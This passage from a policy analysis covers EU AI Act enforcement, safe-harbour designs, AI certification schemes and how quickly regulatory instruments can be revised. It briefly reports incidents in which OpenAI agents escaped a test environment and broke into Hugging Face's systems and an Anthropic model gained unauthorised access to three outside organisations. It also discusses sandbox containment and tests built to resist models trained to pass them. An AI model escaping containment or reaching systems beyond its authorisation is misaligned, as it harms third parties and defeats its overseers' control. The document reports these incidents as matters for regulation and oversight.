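The Commission has been able to enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require providers to correct problems, and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers apply to providers whether or not they have signed the code.

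*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out how the European Commission will use some of its powers. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can demand access to the source code, the weights and the computers that run the model, including all the access the developer's own employees have. It can make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, which makes it harder for the developer to learn their methods and train the next model to pass. It can also appoint outside experts, after checking them for financial and other ties to the developer.

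The Commission can use these investigative powers before it formally opens proceedings that may lead to a fine. It must give the company at least 21 days to reply in writing to its preliminary findings. The reply can be no longer than 50 pages, not counting supporting evidence. The company can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings.

In urgent cases, the regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. The Commission needs only an initial finding that the company has broken the Act, together with a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This may be the most important power for frontier safety, because it can prevent a dangerous release, while a fine might come two years after one.

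A developer might challenge such an order by arguing that the Commission had exceeded its authority. The regulation rests on provisions that let the Commission set procedures for evaluations and fines, and a ban on releasing a model is arguably more than a procedure. The Commission would answer that the Act already lets it ask companies to restrict or withdraw models. No court has ruled on this question.

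The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the calculation is:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a fast-growing developer, the maximum fine could rise during the investigation. If turnover doubled to €40 billion in the year before the decision, the maximum would probably be €1.2 billion. The Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so the actual fine could be much lower.

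The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. This period restarts whenever the Commission takes a step such as requesting information, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers involves two companies that signed the whole code. On 14 October 2026, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic over a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

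OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office some documents voluntarily, but it considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for more (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

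The Safety and Security chapter also covers these subjects, so the requests are consistent with the Commission's promise to focus on whether signatories follow the code. The requests also show that signing does not protect a company from investigation.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could begin in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission publicly confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had also asked whether the incidents affected any organisations based in the EU. The answer could matter because Article 55 deals with systemic risks "at Union level".

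The timing may help OpenAI avoid a fine, because it disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, before the Commission's power to fine providers took effect on 2 August. Article 55 already applied to OpenAI, but EU law generally prohibits a heavier penalty than the one in force when the conduct took place. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that the weaknesses behind the incident had continued after 2 August. The timing might also help Anthropic, depending on when its incidents happened.

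Under Article 101, the Commission can also fine a company for giving an incomplete or misleading reply to a formal request. A company with a good defence on the original incident could therefore still be fined for hiding part of what happened.

### Whether the Act covers testing before release

Some lawyers argue that the Commission cannot act, because both incidents happened during tests. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development work on a model before its provider places it on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

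This argument is strongest for a model the developer never releases. If a company trains an experimental model, tests it internally and deletes it, it has placed nothing on the market, and the exemption's wording seems to cover everything it did. The exemption helps a company much less if it was testing a model it had already released.

The difficult case is a model that escapes during testing and goes on sale months later. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. That wording would achieve little if everything before release were exempt, and providers realistically have to start evaluating a model before they release it. The Commission could therefore argue that, once a company sells a model, it must be able to show that it managed the risks of developing it. People familiar with the planned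 investigations similarly told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures to assess the risks of internal research.

The developer would reply that the Commission is using the later release to regulate a test that was exempt. A court might accept that argument about the escape itself but still let the Commission use the incident as evidence about the released model. If a model escaped a test environment in July and the developer released it in September without improving its safeguards against loss of control, the Commission could base its case on the September release.

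The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". That phrase refers to planned trials of an AI system outside the laboratory, so it would be hard to apply to a test that the company meant to keep isolated, even though the agents did reach the real world.

The code cannot settle the question, because a voluntary text cannot extend the Act. If OpenAI promised in the code to contain its models during development, and a model escaped during a test that a court held to be exempt, OpenAI could have broken its promise but would not have broken the law. The Commission could not fine OpenAI for the escape, but it could become more sceptical when OpenAI cited its adherence to the code as evidence that its released models were safe.

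On balance, the Commission's case is reasonable for models that reach the market but weak for those that never do. If the courts agree, the EU will have little power over a developer that keeps its most capable model for internal use, even though that model may be the most likely to escape.

### How the code could reach a court

The code is hard to challenge directly. The EU courts can annul only acts of EU bodies that have binding legal effects, and the code was written by independent experts, who are not an EU body, and binds only those who sign it. A claimant would have to challenge the Commission's adequacy assessment instead, and could argue that the assessment has legal effects because it gives the code its value as evidence. But the time limit for seeking annulment is normally two months, and it expired in autumn 2025.

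If the Commission assesses a revised code, developers may have a new opportunity to challenge that assessment in court. A signatory would have little reason to do so, since it could refuse to sign the new version or withdraw. A non-signatory such as Meta would have to show that the assessment directly affected its legal position, even though the Act still lets it comply in another way.

Civil society groups face a further obstacle in the *Plaumann* test (1963), which usually requires anyone challenging a decision addressed to others to show that it affects them differently from everyone else. In 1998 the Court of Justice rejected a challenge by Greenpeace and local residents to EU funding for power stations in the Canary Islands, because the funding did not affect them differently from other people in the area. A group worried about catastrophic AI risk would have even more trouble, since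 such a risk threatens almost everyone.

Consumer organisations may have another option, because EU lawmakers added the AI Act to the list of laws that recognised consumer bodies can enforce in national courts. If one sued a developer for failing to assess a risk to its users, the developer might rely on the code in its defence, and the court could then ask the Court of Justice whether the Commission was right to find the code adequate. It is unsettled whether these claims can cover Article 55. The organisation would also have to show possible harm to consumers, which is easier for a chatbot that gives dangerous advice than for a model that helps someone attack a power network.

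Businesses that build products on a general-purpose model can complain to the Commission about its provider, but campaign groups have no equivalent right. If the Commission opens proceedings after such a complaint, it must hear the business's views before closing the case.

A challenge to a fine would be the most direct way for a court to decide how much testing Article 55 requires and how much weight the code deserves. Suppose the Commission fined a non-signatory €600 million because its hacking tests were less thorough than those in the code. The company could argue that Article 55 required less and that the Commission had treated a voluntary code as compulsory. As part of its case against the fine, it might also be able to argue that the adequacy assessment was unlawful, even though the two-month period for challenging that assessment had passed.

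By contrast, a signatory would argue that the fine was unfair because it had followed a code the Commission had found adequate. The Commission would answer that following the code was never conclusive proof of compliance. If the court sided with the company, the code would become something close to a safe harbour, whatever the Commission had intended.

Either company would risk a larger fine by suing, because Article 101 lets the Court of Justice of the European Union increase a fine as well as cancel or reduce it.

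## Safe harbours and presumptions of compliance

A company that follows the EU code gains useful evidence of compliance, but the Commission can still fine it. Other laws offer firmer protection to companies that follow a standard or obtain a certificate. Lawmakers and lobbyists often call all these arrangements safe harbours, although they work in five different ways.

### Five kinds of protection

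Suppose a law requires frontier developers to have adequate safeguards against hacking, and protects any developer that runs a specified test. A developer runs the test and releases its model, which criminals then use to break into a hospital's network.

| Device | Who must prove what | What defeats the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | The developer shows that it qualifies, for example by running the test; nobody has to prove anything about its safeguards | Only an exception in the law itself, such as one for intentional misconduct |
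| Deemed compliance | The developer shows that it took the specified measures | Proof that it skipped a measure, but not proof that the measures were inadequate |
| Rebuttable presumption | The developer shows that it met the standard; the other side must then prove that the safeguards were inadequate | Sufficient proof that they were inadequate |
| Affirmative defence | The other side proves the breach; the developer must then prove every element of the defence | A gap in the developer's proof of any element |
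| Reduced penalty | The regulator proves the breach; the developer gives reasons for leniency | A decision that the developer does not deserve leniency |

Full immunity usually ends a case before anyone examines the safeguards. For example, a US statute on public health emergencies protects makers of pandemic vaccines from injury claims unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

The UK's Online Safety Act treats platforms that follow Ofcom's codes as complying with the duties those codes cover. Deemed compliance like this normally covers only duties in the same statute. If an AI developer had such protection, the regulator could not fine it for breaching those duties, but a hospital, for example, could still sue it for negligence.

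A rebuttable presumption and an affirmative defence differ most when the evidence is unclear. If nobody can tell whether a developer's safeguards were adequate, the developer wins under a presumption but loses under a defence that requires it to prove they were. However, some defences are very easy to prove. If the developer only has to produce a safety certificate, the defence works much like immunity.

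### What the burden of proof is worth

An example with invented figures shows how much the burden of proof can matter. A developer faces a €40 million penalty if its safeguards were inadequate. Its lawyers think there is a 20% chance that the evidence will show the safeguards were inadequate, a 30% chance that it will show they were adequate, and a 50% chance that it will be inconclusive.

If the developer has to prove that its safeguards were adequate, it loses the inconclusive cases as well as the bad ones:

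(0.20 + 0.50) × €40 million = €28 million

If it meets a standard that creates a presumption in its favour, the regulator loses the inconclusive cases:

0.20 × €40 million = €8 million

The presumption is therefore worth €20 million to the developer, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of inconclusive evidence, so it would be worth spending €15 million to meet the standard. A 25% reduction in the penalty would be worth only €7 million, because it would lower the expected cost from €28 million to €21 million.

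Now suppose better tests cut the chance of inconclusive evidence to 10%, with a 36% chance of bad evidence and 54% of good evidence. The expected penalty is €18.4 million without the presumption and €14.4 million with it. The presumption is worth only €4 million, so the developer would need another reason to spend €15 million on meeting the standard. Presumptions give companies the strongest incentive to meet a standard when safety is hardest to measure, which is also when the standard is most likely to be wrong.

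This calculation assumes that the developer would otherwise carry the burden of proof. In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person already carries it, so a presumption that the developer took reasonable care changes little unless rebutting it also requires unusually strong evidence. Several American proposals have offered presumptions of this kind, which may help companies less than they appear to.

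### Harmonised standards and the courts

Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the Act's obligations, to the extent that the standard covers them. Meeting a standard on testing for dangerous abilities would therefore create no presumption that a provider had protected its model weights. The Commission could rebut the presumption by showing that the model did not satisfy the Act.

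The Act lets providers use the GPAI Code "until a harmonised standard is published". But the Commission's 2023 request to the European standards bodies covered high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment tools, and not the duties of general-purpose model providers. In the meantime, frontier developers have had only the code, which has a weaker legal effect than a harmonised standard.

Industry experts do much of the drafting of harmonised standards, and the EU courts have gradually brought these standards under public control. In *James Elliott* (C-613/14, 2016), an Irish builder sued the supplier of crushed rock that had swelled under a youth centre and damaged the building. The contract required the rock to meet an Irish standard that implemented a harmonised one. The Court of Justice held that it could interpret the harmonised standard because the standard was part of EU law, even though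 a private body had written it. The Commission had requested the standard, supervised its drafting and given it legal effect by publishing its reference.

The Court also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not determine whether the rock was of acceptable quality under Irish sales law. Similarly, a frontier developer might satisfy the Commission by meeting a harmonised standard and still lose a damages claim in a national court.

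*James Elliott* settled that the Court can interpret a standard, but left it less clear how closely the Court would examine whether a standard's technical content is good enough. A dispute about cigarettes suggests the Court may be cautious about doing so. An EU directive requires manufacturers to measure tar and nicotine using standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A Dutch anti-smoking foundation argued that the method understated emissions because smokers cover tiny holes in the filter with their fingers and lips, while the testing machine left them open. It also objected to the tobacco industry's part in writing the standards.

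In *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (C-160/20, 2022), the Court upheld the directive despite the industry's involvement. But it held that standards not published in the EU's Official Journal could bind only companies with access to them, not the general public. A safety group could make a similar complaint about an AI standard that tested models with their safeguards on even though real attackers knew how to remove them.

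People also need to read a standard before they can criticise it. Standards bodies usually sell their texts, and the Commission cited copyright when it refused to give two nonprofits copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P, 2024), the Court of Justice ruled for the nonprofits, because the public interest in free access to the law outweighed the reasons for secrecy. If a harmonised standard for frontier models set a threshold for dangerous hacking ability, researchers could use this ruling to demand the text.

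### The Texas defences

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* protects a defendant that discovers its own violation through feedback from others, testing such as red-teaming, following state agency guidelines, or an internal review. Only the internal review route requires the company to comply substantially with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. People often describe the Act as giving companies a defence if they follow NIST's AI risk framework, but its wording is narrower than that.

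A company that follows the NIST framework perfectly would not qualify if it learns of its violation from the attorney general, but one that finds the violation by red-teaming would qualify even if it had never used the framework. The text does not explicitly require the company to fix what it finds, although a court might be reluctant to excuse a company that did nothing. A separate provision gives companies 60 days to cure a violation before the attorney general can sue.

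The Act also presumes that a person "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", and a company does not have to do anything to qualify. But the chapter imposes no general duty of reasonable care. Most of its bans on private companies cover intentional conduct, such as deliberately designing a system to encourage self-harm or crime, so the presumption has little effect.

These rules cover frontier developers whose products Texans use. The most useful one for them is a separate defence that applies when someone else uses the system in a prohibited way. If criminals use a general-purpose model for fraud, its developer can raise this defence against a claim under the Act. The rules give developers little reason to test for hacking ability, because the Act does not require such tests and its maximum penalty for a single violation that cannot be cured is $200,000. The defences apply only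 to cases the attorney general brings under the Act, so they do not block a hospital's negligence claim.

### What remains of Colorado's presumption

Colorado's 2024 law would have required companies to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that influence decisions such as hiring and lending. According to Plural Policy's summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a developer that complied with specified provisions, including those on disclosures to its business customers, would have had a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care.

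The businesses using these systems would have had a similar presumption in cases brought by the attorney general. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) gave it to a business that "complied with this section", but the same section contained the duty of reasonable care. Read literally, the bill required a business to prove it had used reasonable care in order to be presumed to have used it. A court would probably have avoided this circularity by looking only at the section's specific requirements, such as impact assessments and a risk management programme. NIST's framework and an ISO standard were among the benchmarks for judging that programme.

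The presumption never came into use. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, shortly before its start date, and removed the duty of reasonable care on which the presumption depended, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, compliance with the new law is no defence to a breach of any other law.

Some weaker protections remain. The new law treats insurers as complying when they practise insurance if they are subject to the state's existing rules on algorithms. Until 2030, companies will often get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general sues, and a court can reduce the penalty if a company fixed a violation discovered during the case. The attorney general can also write new presumptions into the rules on when a system "materially influences" a decision, but those would concern whether the law applies at all.

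Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that businesses will keep using governance frameworks and standards to demonstrate reasonable care. Businesses can still cite these in other kinds of case, such as negligence claims, but only as evidence of reasonable care.

The new law will rarely affect a frontier developer's general chatbot. It excludes conversational tools that nobody markets or configures for important decisions about people, if a usage policy prohibits such use. The law would cover a developer that sells its model as a recruitment tool, but it deals with notices, records and human review, not catastrophic risk.

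### SB 53's federal option

California's SB 53 contains a deemed-compliance provision designed specifically for frontier developers, but it applies only to the duty to report critical safety incidents. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. Once a developer declares that it will follow the designated document, it is "deemed in compliance" with California's reporting section to the extent that it does so, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack.

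If the developer breaks the federal rule after making this declaration, it also violates SB 53. For example, the office might designate federal guidance that calls for reports within 72 hours. A developer that opted in and reported an incident after five days would then violate state law, even though it met California's usual 15-day deadline. If it were a large developer, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, even if no federal agency could impose one.

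A federal guidance document that is not binding under federal law could thus bind a developer under California law. The developer would accept that risk to avoid preparing two sets of reports. California would also take a risk, because the designated rule need not require reports to the state. Unless federal officials passed the information on, the state could learn of an incident late or not at all.

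The option has no effect until the office designates something. The federal task force's demand for immediate notification would be a poor candidate for designation unless officials turned it into a document with clear reporting standards.

### Private certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

A more ambitious proposal would protect developers that obtain private certification. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that a government commission should license several private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers once a year. Participation would be voluntary, and a certified developer would be immune from tort claims over harm caused by people who misused its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

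Under this scheme, the hospital in the earlier example would lose its case if it could prove only ordinary carelessness. Ball's scheme would not affect other claims, including consumer protection cases and claims over a company's own use of its models. A developer whose agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, would get no protection.

Ball mainly argues that AI is a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company, and Ball thinks it would be just as unworkable to make developers pay for everything people do with AI. Without a safe harbour, judges and juries with no particular expertise would write the first safety standards based on whichever accidents reached court, and one bad ruling might hold back the American industry for months.

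The comparison with electricity is weak because a developer has more control over misuse than a power company does. A developer can train its model to refuse many hacking requests and can monitor suspicious accounts, while a power company cannot supply electricity that won't run a hacker's computer. Ball lists usage monitoring and resistance to jailbreaks among the safeguards that frontier governance should encourage. The case for excusing a developer from ordinary care weakens as its control over misuse grows.

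Ball also offered weaker versions, in which full immunity might apply only to incidents below a limit, such as $500 million of property damage, with a rebuttable presumption or no protection above it. Developers could then still be liable for the disasters that most concern governments, but fewer might volunteer if they remained exposed to the largest claims.

### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

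California's SB 813 would have put a similar idea into law. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill. The March 2025 version made certification an affirmative defence to claims for injury and property damage, except for intentional misconduct. It was broader than Ball's proposal because it was not limited to misuse by others and protected even grossly negligent companies.

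The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) called this "near total immunity". It gave the example of a company that puts certified self-driving software in its vehicles despite noticing serious safety problems. If a vehicle then killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the software's developer. The committee thought the defence would also discourage companies from looking for dangers, since ignorance would help them show they had not caused harm intentionally.

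The bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care, available only to developers. Claimants already had to prove carelessness, and the amendment let them overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. After this change, the protection was probably of little use to a developer facing a well-prepared claimant.

Later versions of the bill dropped even the presumption. California enacted it on 9 September 2026, and the final text (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". Developers do not have to use these organizations. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit met a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

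This is close to what the bill's opponents wanted. In 2025 the Consumer Attorneys of California argued that no special defence was necessary because courts could already consider whether a company followed meaningful safety standards. A developer may still want an audit to reassure customers or to produce evidence for a future trial. It will have less reason to volunteer for one than under Ball's proposal, but the public will also lose less if the auditor does a poor job.

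### Capture and lenient certifiers

A certifier's approval is very valuable to developers if it blocks lawsuits, and they have a reason to buy it from whichever certifier scrutinises them least. The Judiciary Committee warned of a "race to the bottom". It also noted that Fathom expected only a handful of organisations, including Fathom, to qualify as certifiers. With so few experts available, certifiers would probably hire from the companies they assess, and those staff might hope to return there.

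Credit rating is one discouraging precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. The official US inquiry found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006. Investors could see the losses within a few years, but a lenient AI certifier might look competent for much longer, because the catastrophes it is supposed to prevent are rare.

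Ball anticipated this problem. If the government found a certifier negligent, it could revoke the certifier's licence, and every developer the certifier had approved would lose its protection. A careful developer would therefore avoid a lax certifier, because a disaster caused by another of the certifier's clients could expose the developer to lawsuits.

The threat of revocation may not be credible if the certifier is large. If one body had certified three of the leading developers, officials might hesitate to expose all three to liability because of one developer's failure. Revocation might also come too late to help people already hurt. Under the original SB 813, protection depended on whether the model had a certificate at the time of the injury, so revoking the certifier's status later would not have revived the victim's claim.

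An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better safeguard. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and spot-checked their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment tested several reforms together, and pollution is easier to measure than a model's ability to evade human control. Still, the results are good evidence that who selects and pays an auditor affects what the auditor reports.

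Random assignment would remove some of the competition that Ball values, since developers could no longer choose the certifier with the most efficient methods. A government could keep part of the benefit by letting certifiers compete for licences on the quality of their tests, then assigning developers to the licensed certifiers. The criteria in the enacted SB 813 cover conflicts of interest and rule out payment that depends on the result, but the company under assessment can still choose and pay its auditor.

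### American limits on private power

A certification scheme with legal force could also face a constitutional challenge. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. The Court objected to giving private parties power over competitors whose interests might conflict with theirs.

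Private bodies may still help if a public authority makes the decisions. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a telecommunications subsidy programme in which a private company estimated how much money the programme needed. The Federal Communications Commission could revise the estimates and remained in charge.

These cases concern federal law, so the validity of a state scheme would depend largely on the state's own constitution. The Texas Supreme Court held in 1997 that the state had given too much power to a private foundation, run by cotton growers, that charged farmers for eradicating an insect pest. California courts generally ask whether the legislature settled the basic policy and provided safeguards against abuse. A coalition of technology and children's groups similarly argued that terms in the original SB 813, such as "acceptable mitigation of risk", gave the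 attorney general too little direction in choosing certifiers.

Developers would struggle to object to a scheme they had chosen to join, but injured people would have a stronger objection, because a certificate they had no say in could defeat their claims. A legislature can generally limit negligence claims itself, so injured people would object that it had let a private body decide which companies deserved protection. A state could weaken this objection by having a public agency approve each standard before it took legal effect, much as the European Commission does with harmonised standards. The enacted SB 813 largely avoids the objection, because a court can still reject the auditor's conclusions.

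## How quickly each instrument can be changed, and by whom

Tests for dangerous abilities can go out of date within months, so the value of a code, standard or safe harbour depends partly on who can revise it and how quickly. The dates of recent revisions are a better guide to that speed than the type of instrument, because some soft instruments took longer to write than a statute took to amend.

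### A company's own policy

Anthropic can change its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, without giving the public advance notice. Under the policy, the chief executive and the official in charge of it propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. Anthropic promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect.

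The changelog in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists eight revisions since September 2023. The first came after almost 13 months. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026, then revised it four more times by 8 July, at intervals of 27 to 43 days.

The February rewrite dropped Anthropic's best-known promise, made in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks at an acceptable level. The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the original policy required a pause if adequate safeguards were not ready in time. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

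Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead over every competitor in building a highly capable model. The second is when there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the catastrophic risks, in which case Anthropic will delay until it can match them. Neither promise applies if Anthropic is in a close race with at least one careless rival, which is when a pause would hurt it most.

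Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. An executive made a similar point to TIME, according to Semafor. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic also had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so the change did not breach the policy's own terms. But it shows that outsiders could not rely on the promise to last once it became hard to keep.

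Anthropic's smaller revisions have both loosened and tightened its commitments. In 2024 it found that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one led to rushed work (Anthropic, 2026). On 14 May 2025, eight days before it first activated its next level of security, it decided that this level did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. In April 2026 it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

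### Frameworks under SB 53

California's SB 53 leaves the developer in control of its framework but requires a review at least once a year. The developer has 30 days to publish and justify a material change, and *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) does not require it to publish before the change takes effect. A developer could therefore remove a test on 1 March, release a model on 2 March, and publish the change and its justification on 31 March. If it left the old framework on its website in the meantime, it might breach the Act's ban on misleading statements.

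SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause commitments, but the Act's duty to justify changes may not have applied. Anthropic says it addresses the Act's requirements in separate compliance documents. A company that keeps its most ambitious promises outside its statutory framework can withdraw them without having to justify the change under the Act.

The legislature, not the developer, decides who SB 53 covers. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", which depends on a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but only the legislature can adopt its recommendations. SB 53 took 265 days from introduction to signature and another three months to take effect.

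### EU guidance and the GPAI Code

Regulators can usually revise guidance faster than codes because fewer people have to agree. The Commission opened a consultation on its guidelines for general-purpose models on 22 April 2025 and published them on 18 July, 87 days later. Companies do not have to accept new guidance, but the regulator will apply it to their later conduct.

The GPAI Code took almost four times as long, at 345 days from the AI Office's call for participants on 30 July 2024 to the Commission's publication of the code on 10 July 2025. The opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and nearly 1,000 people attended the first plenary at the end of September. The independent experts then produced drafts on 14 November, 19 December and 11 March. The AI Act required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025, so it was published 69 days late.

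Getting support for the code took longer than drafting it. The experts produced a second draft, almost twice as long as the first, in five weeks, but needed four months to get from the third draft to a final version that the main companies would sign and the Commission would endorse. They did not need a consensus and adopted some measures that many participants opposed, but the code would have been of little use without signatories.

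The European Commission says the AI Office will review the code at least every two years and may propose a streamlined process for updates. The AI Office can also issue guidance to clarify the code without amending it. If the text changes, the AI Office will invite signatories to sign the new version, and they can refuse or withdraw from the code. A signatory that refused would probably argue that it could still rely on the 2025 version, which the Commission had found adequate. That argument would be weaker once the Commission had endorsed stricter measures for the same risk.

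### UK codes and American rules

Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom must consult on a code and send it to the secretary of state, who can direct changes on certain grounds and then lays it before Parliament. Either House then has 40 days to reject it, not counting longer recesses. If neither does, Ofcom issues the code, which comes into force 21 days later. The new version applies to every company covered by the duty, although a company can comply with the duty in another way.

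Ofcom began consulting on its first codes, on illegal content, on 9 November 2023. It sent them to Parliament on 16 December 2024, and they came into force on 17 March 2025, 494 days after the consultation began. Parliament's scrutiny and the final waiting period took only 91 of those days. Removing Parliament would therefore have saved three months, but consultation and redrafting would still have taken more than a year. The Act lets Ofcom skip both consultation and Parliament for minor amendments if the secretary of state agrees. In a code for frontier AI, correcting a test's name might qualify as minor, but lowering the threshold for dangerous hacking ability probably would not.

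Binding US rules, which agencies must normally open to public comment, can take even longer. The FTC proposed a rule on 23 March 2023 to make subscriptions easier to cancel, and adopted it 573 days later, on 16 October 2024. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025 because the FTC had left out a preliminary economic analysis. The FTC had to use its special procedure for rules on deceptive practices, so ordinary rules may be quicker.

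The closest American example for frontier AI is a rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 under the ordinary rulemaking procedure. It would have required quarterly reports from developers training models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The department allowed 30 days for comments, but the rule was still not final four months after the proposal, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

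### European standards and the AI Act's timetable

Harmonised standards have been the slowest instrument. The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023 and originally wanted them by April 2025. European standards bodies must draft each one, consult national members and hold votes, and the Commission must then decide whether to cite it in the Official Journal. Following a standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it. More than three years after the request, the standards committee still needed more time, according to Data Protection Report (2026).

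The delay led the EU to amend the AI Act. The Commission submitted its proposal on 19 November 2025, and three advisory opinions followed between March and May 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Parliament approved the compromise on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council adopted it on 29 June. The amendment took effect on 27 July, 250 days after the proposal and six days before the first high-risk rules were due to apply.

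The amendment postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for stand-alone systems and by a year for AI built into regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the Commission wanted the duties to start only after it had confirmed that standards were available, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates. The duties will begin in December 2027 even if the standards are still missing, in which case companies will have to show compliance without them.

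### The timetables compared with AI progress

The UK's minister for AI reported that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models can reliably finish doubles every five months. If that rate holds during a revision that takes *m* months, models can finish tasks 2<sup>*m*/5</sup> times as long at the end as at the start. The table applies this formula to each example.

| Instrument | Who can change it | Measured example | Growth in task length over that time | Must companies accept the new version? |
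|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company | Anthropic's policy: 27 to 43 days between versions after February 2026 | 1.1- to 1.2-fold | The company writes it |
| SB 53 framework | The developer | Up to 30 days to publish a change it has already made | Up to 1.1-fold | The developer writes it |
| Regulator guidance | The regulator | Commission guidelines: 87 days | 1.5-fold | No, but the regulator will apply it |
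| Statutory amendment | The legislature; in the EU, Parliament and the Council on a Commission proposal | AI Act timetable: 250 days | 3-fold | Yes |
| GPAI Code | Experts drafted it; the Commission assesses it | First version: 345 days | 5-fold | No; they must sign again |
| UK statutory code | Ofcom, subject to the secretary of state and Parliament | First online safety codes: 494 days | 9-fold | It applies automatically, but they can comply another way |
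| US rule | The agency | FTC subscription rule: 573 days | 14-fold | Yes |
| Harmonised standard | Standards bodies write it; the Commission cites it | High-risk AI: incomplete after 38 months | Over 190-fold | No, but they need a cited standard for the presumption |

Some of these comparisons are unfair to codes. The GPAI Code and Ofcom's first codes were new documents, and changing one threshold in an existing code should take less time than writing 60 pages. All three EU institutions also hurried to meet a deadline for the EU amendment.

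Even so, all of the public procedures are much slower than the pace of model releases. OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. A company that released a new model every two months would release about eight in the time Ofcom took to bring a code from consultation into force. If a safe harbour's conditions refer to a code or standard, developers can keep their protection by running an outdated test until someone updates that code or standard.

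### Legal brakes on a change of policy

Public bodies also have to take account of people who relied on the old rules. Under the English doctrine of legitimate expectation, a court can sometimes hold a public body to a promise even after its policy has changed. In *Coughlan* (1999), a health authority had promised a small group of severely disabled patients a home for life at Mardon House, then decided to close it. The Court of Appeal held that breaking the promise was unfair enough to be an abuse of power.

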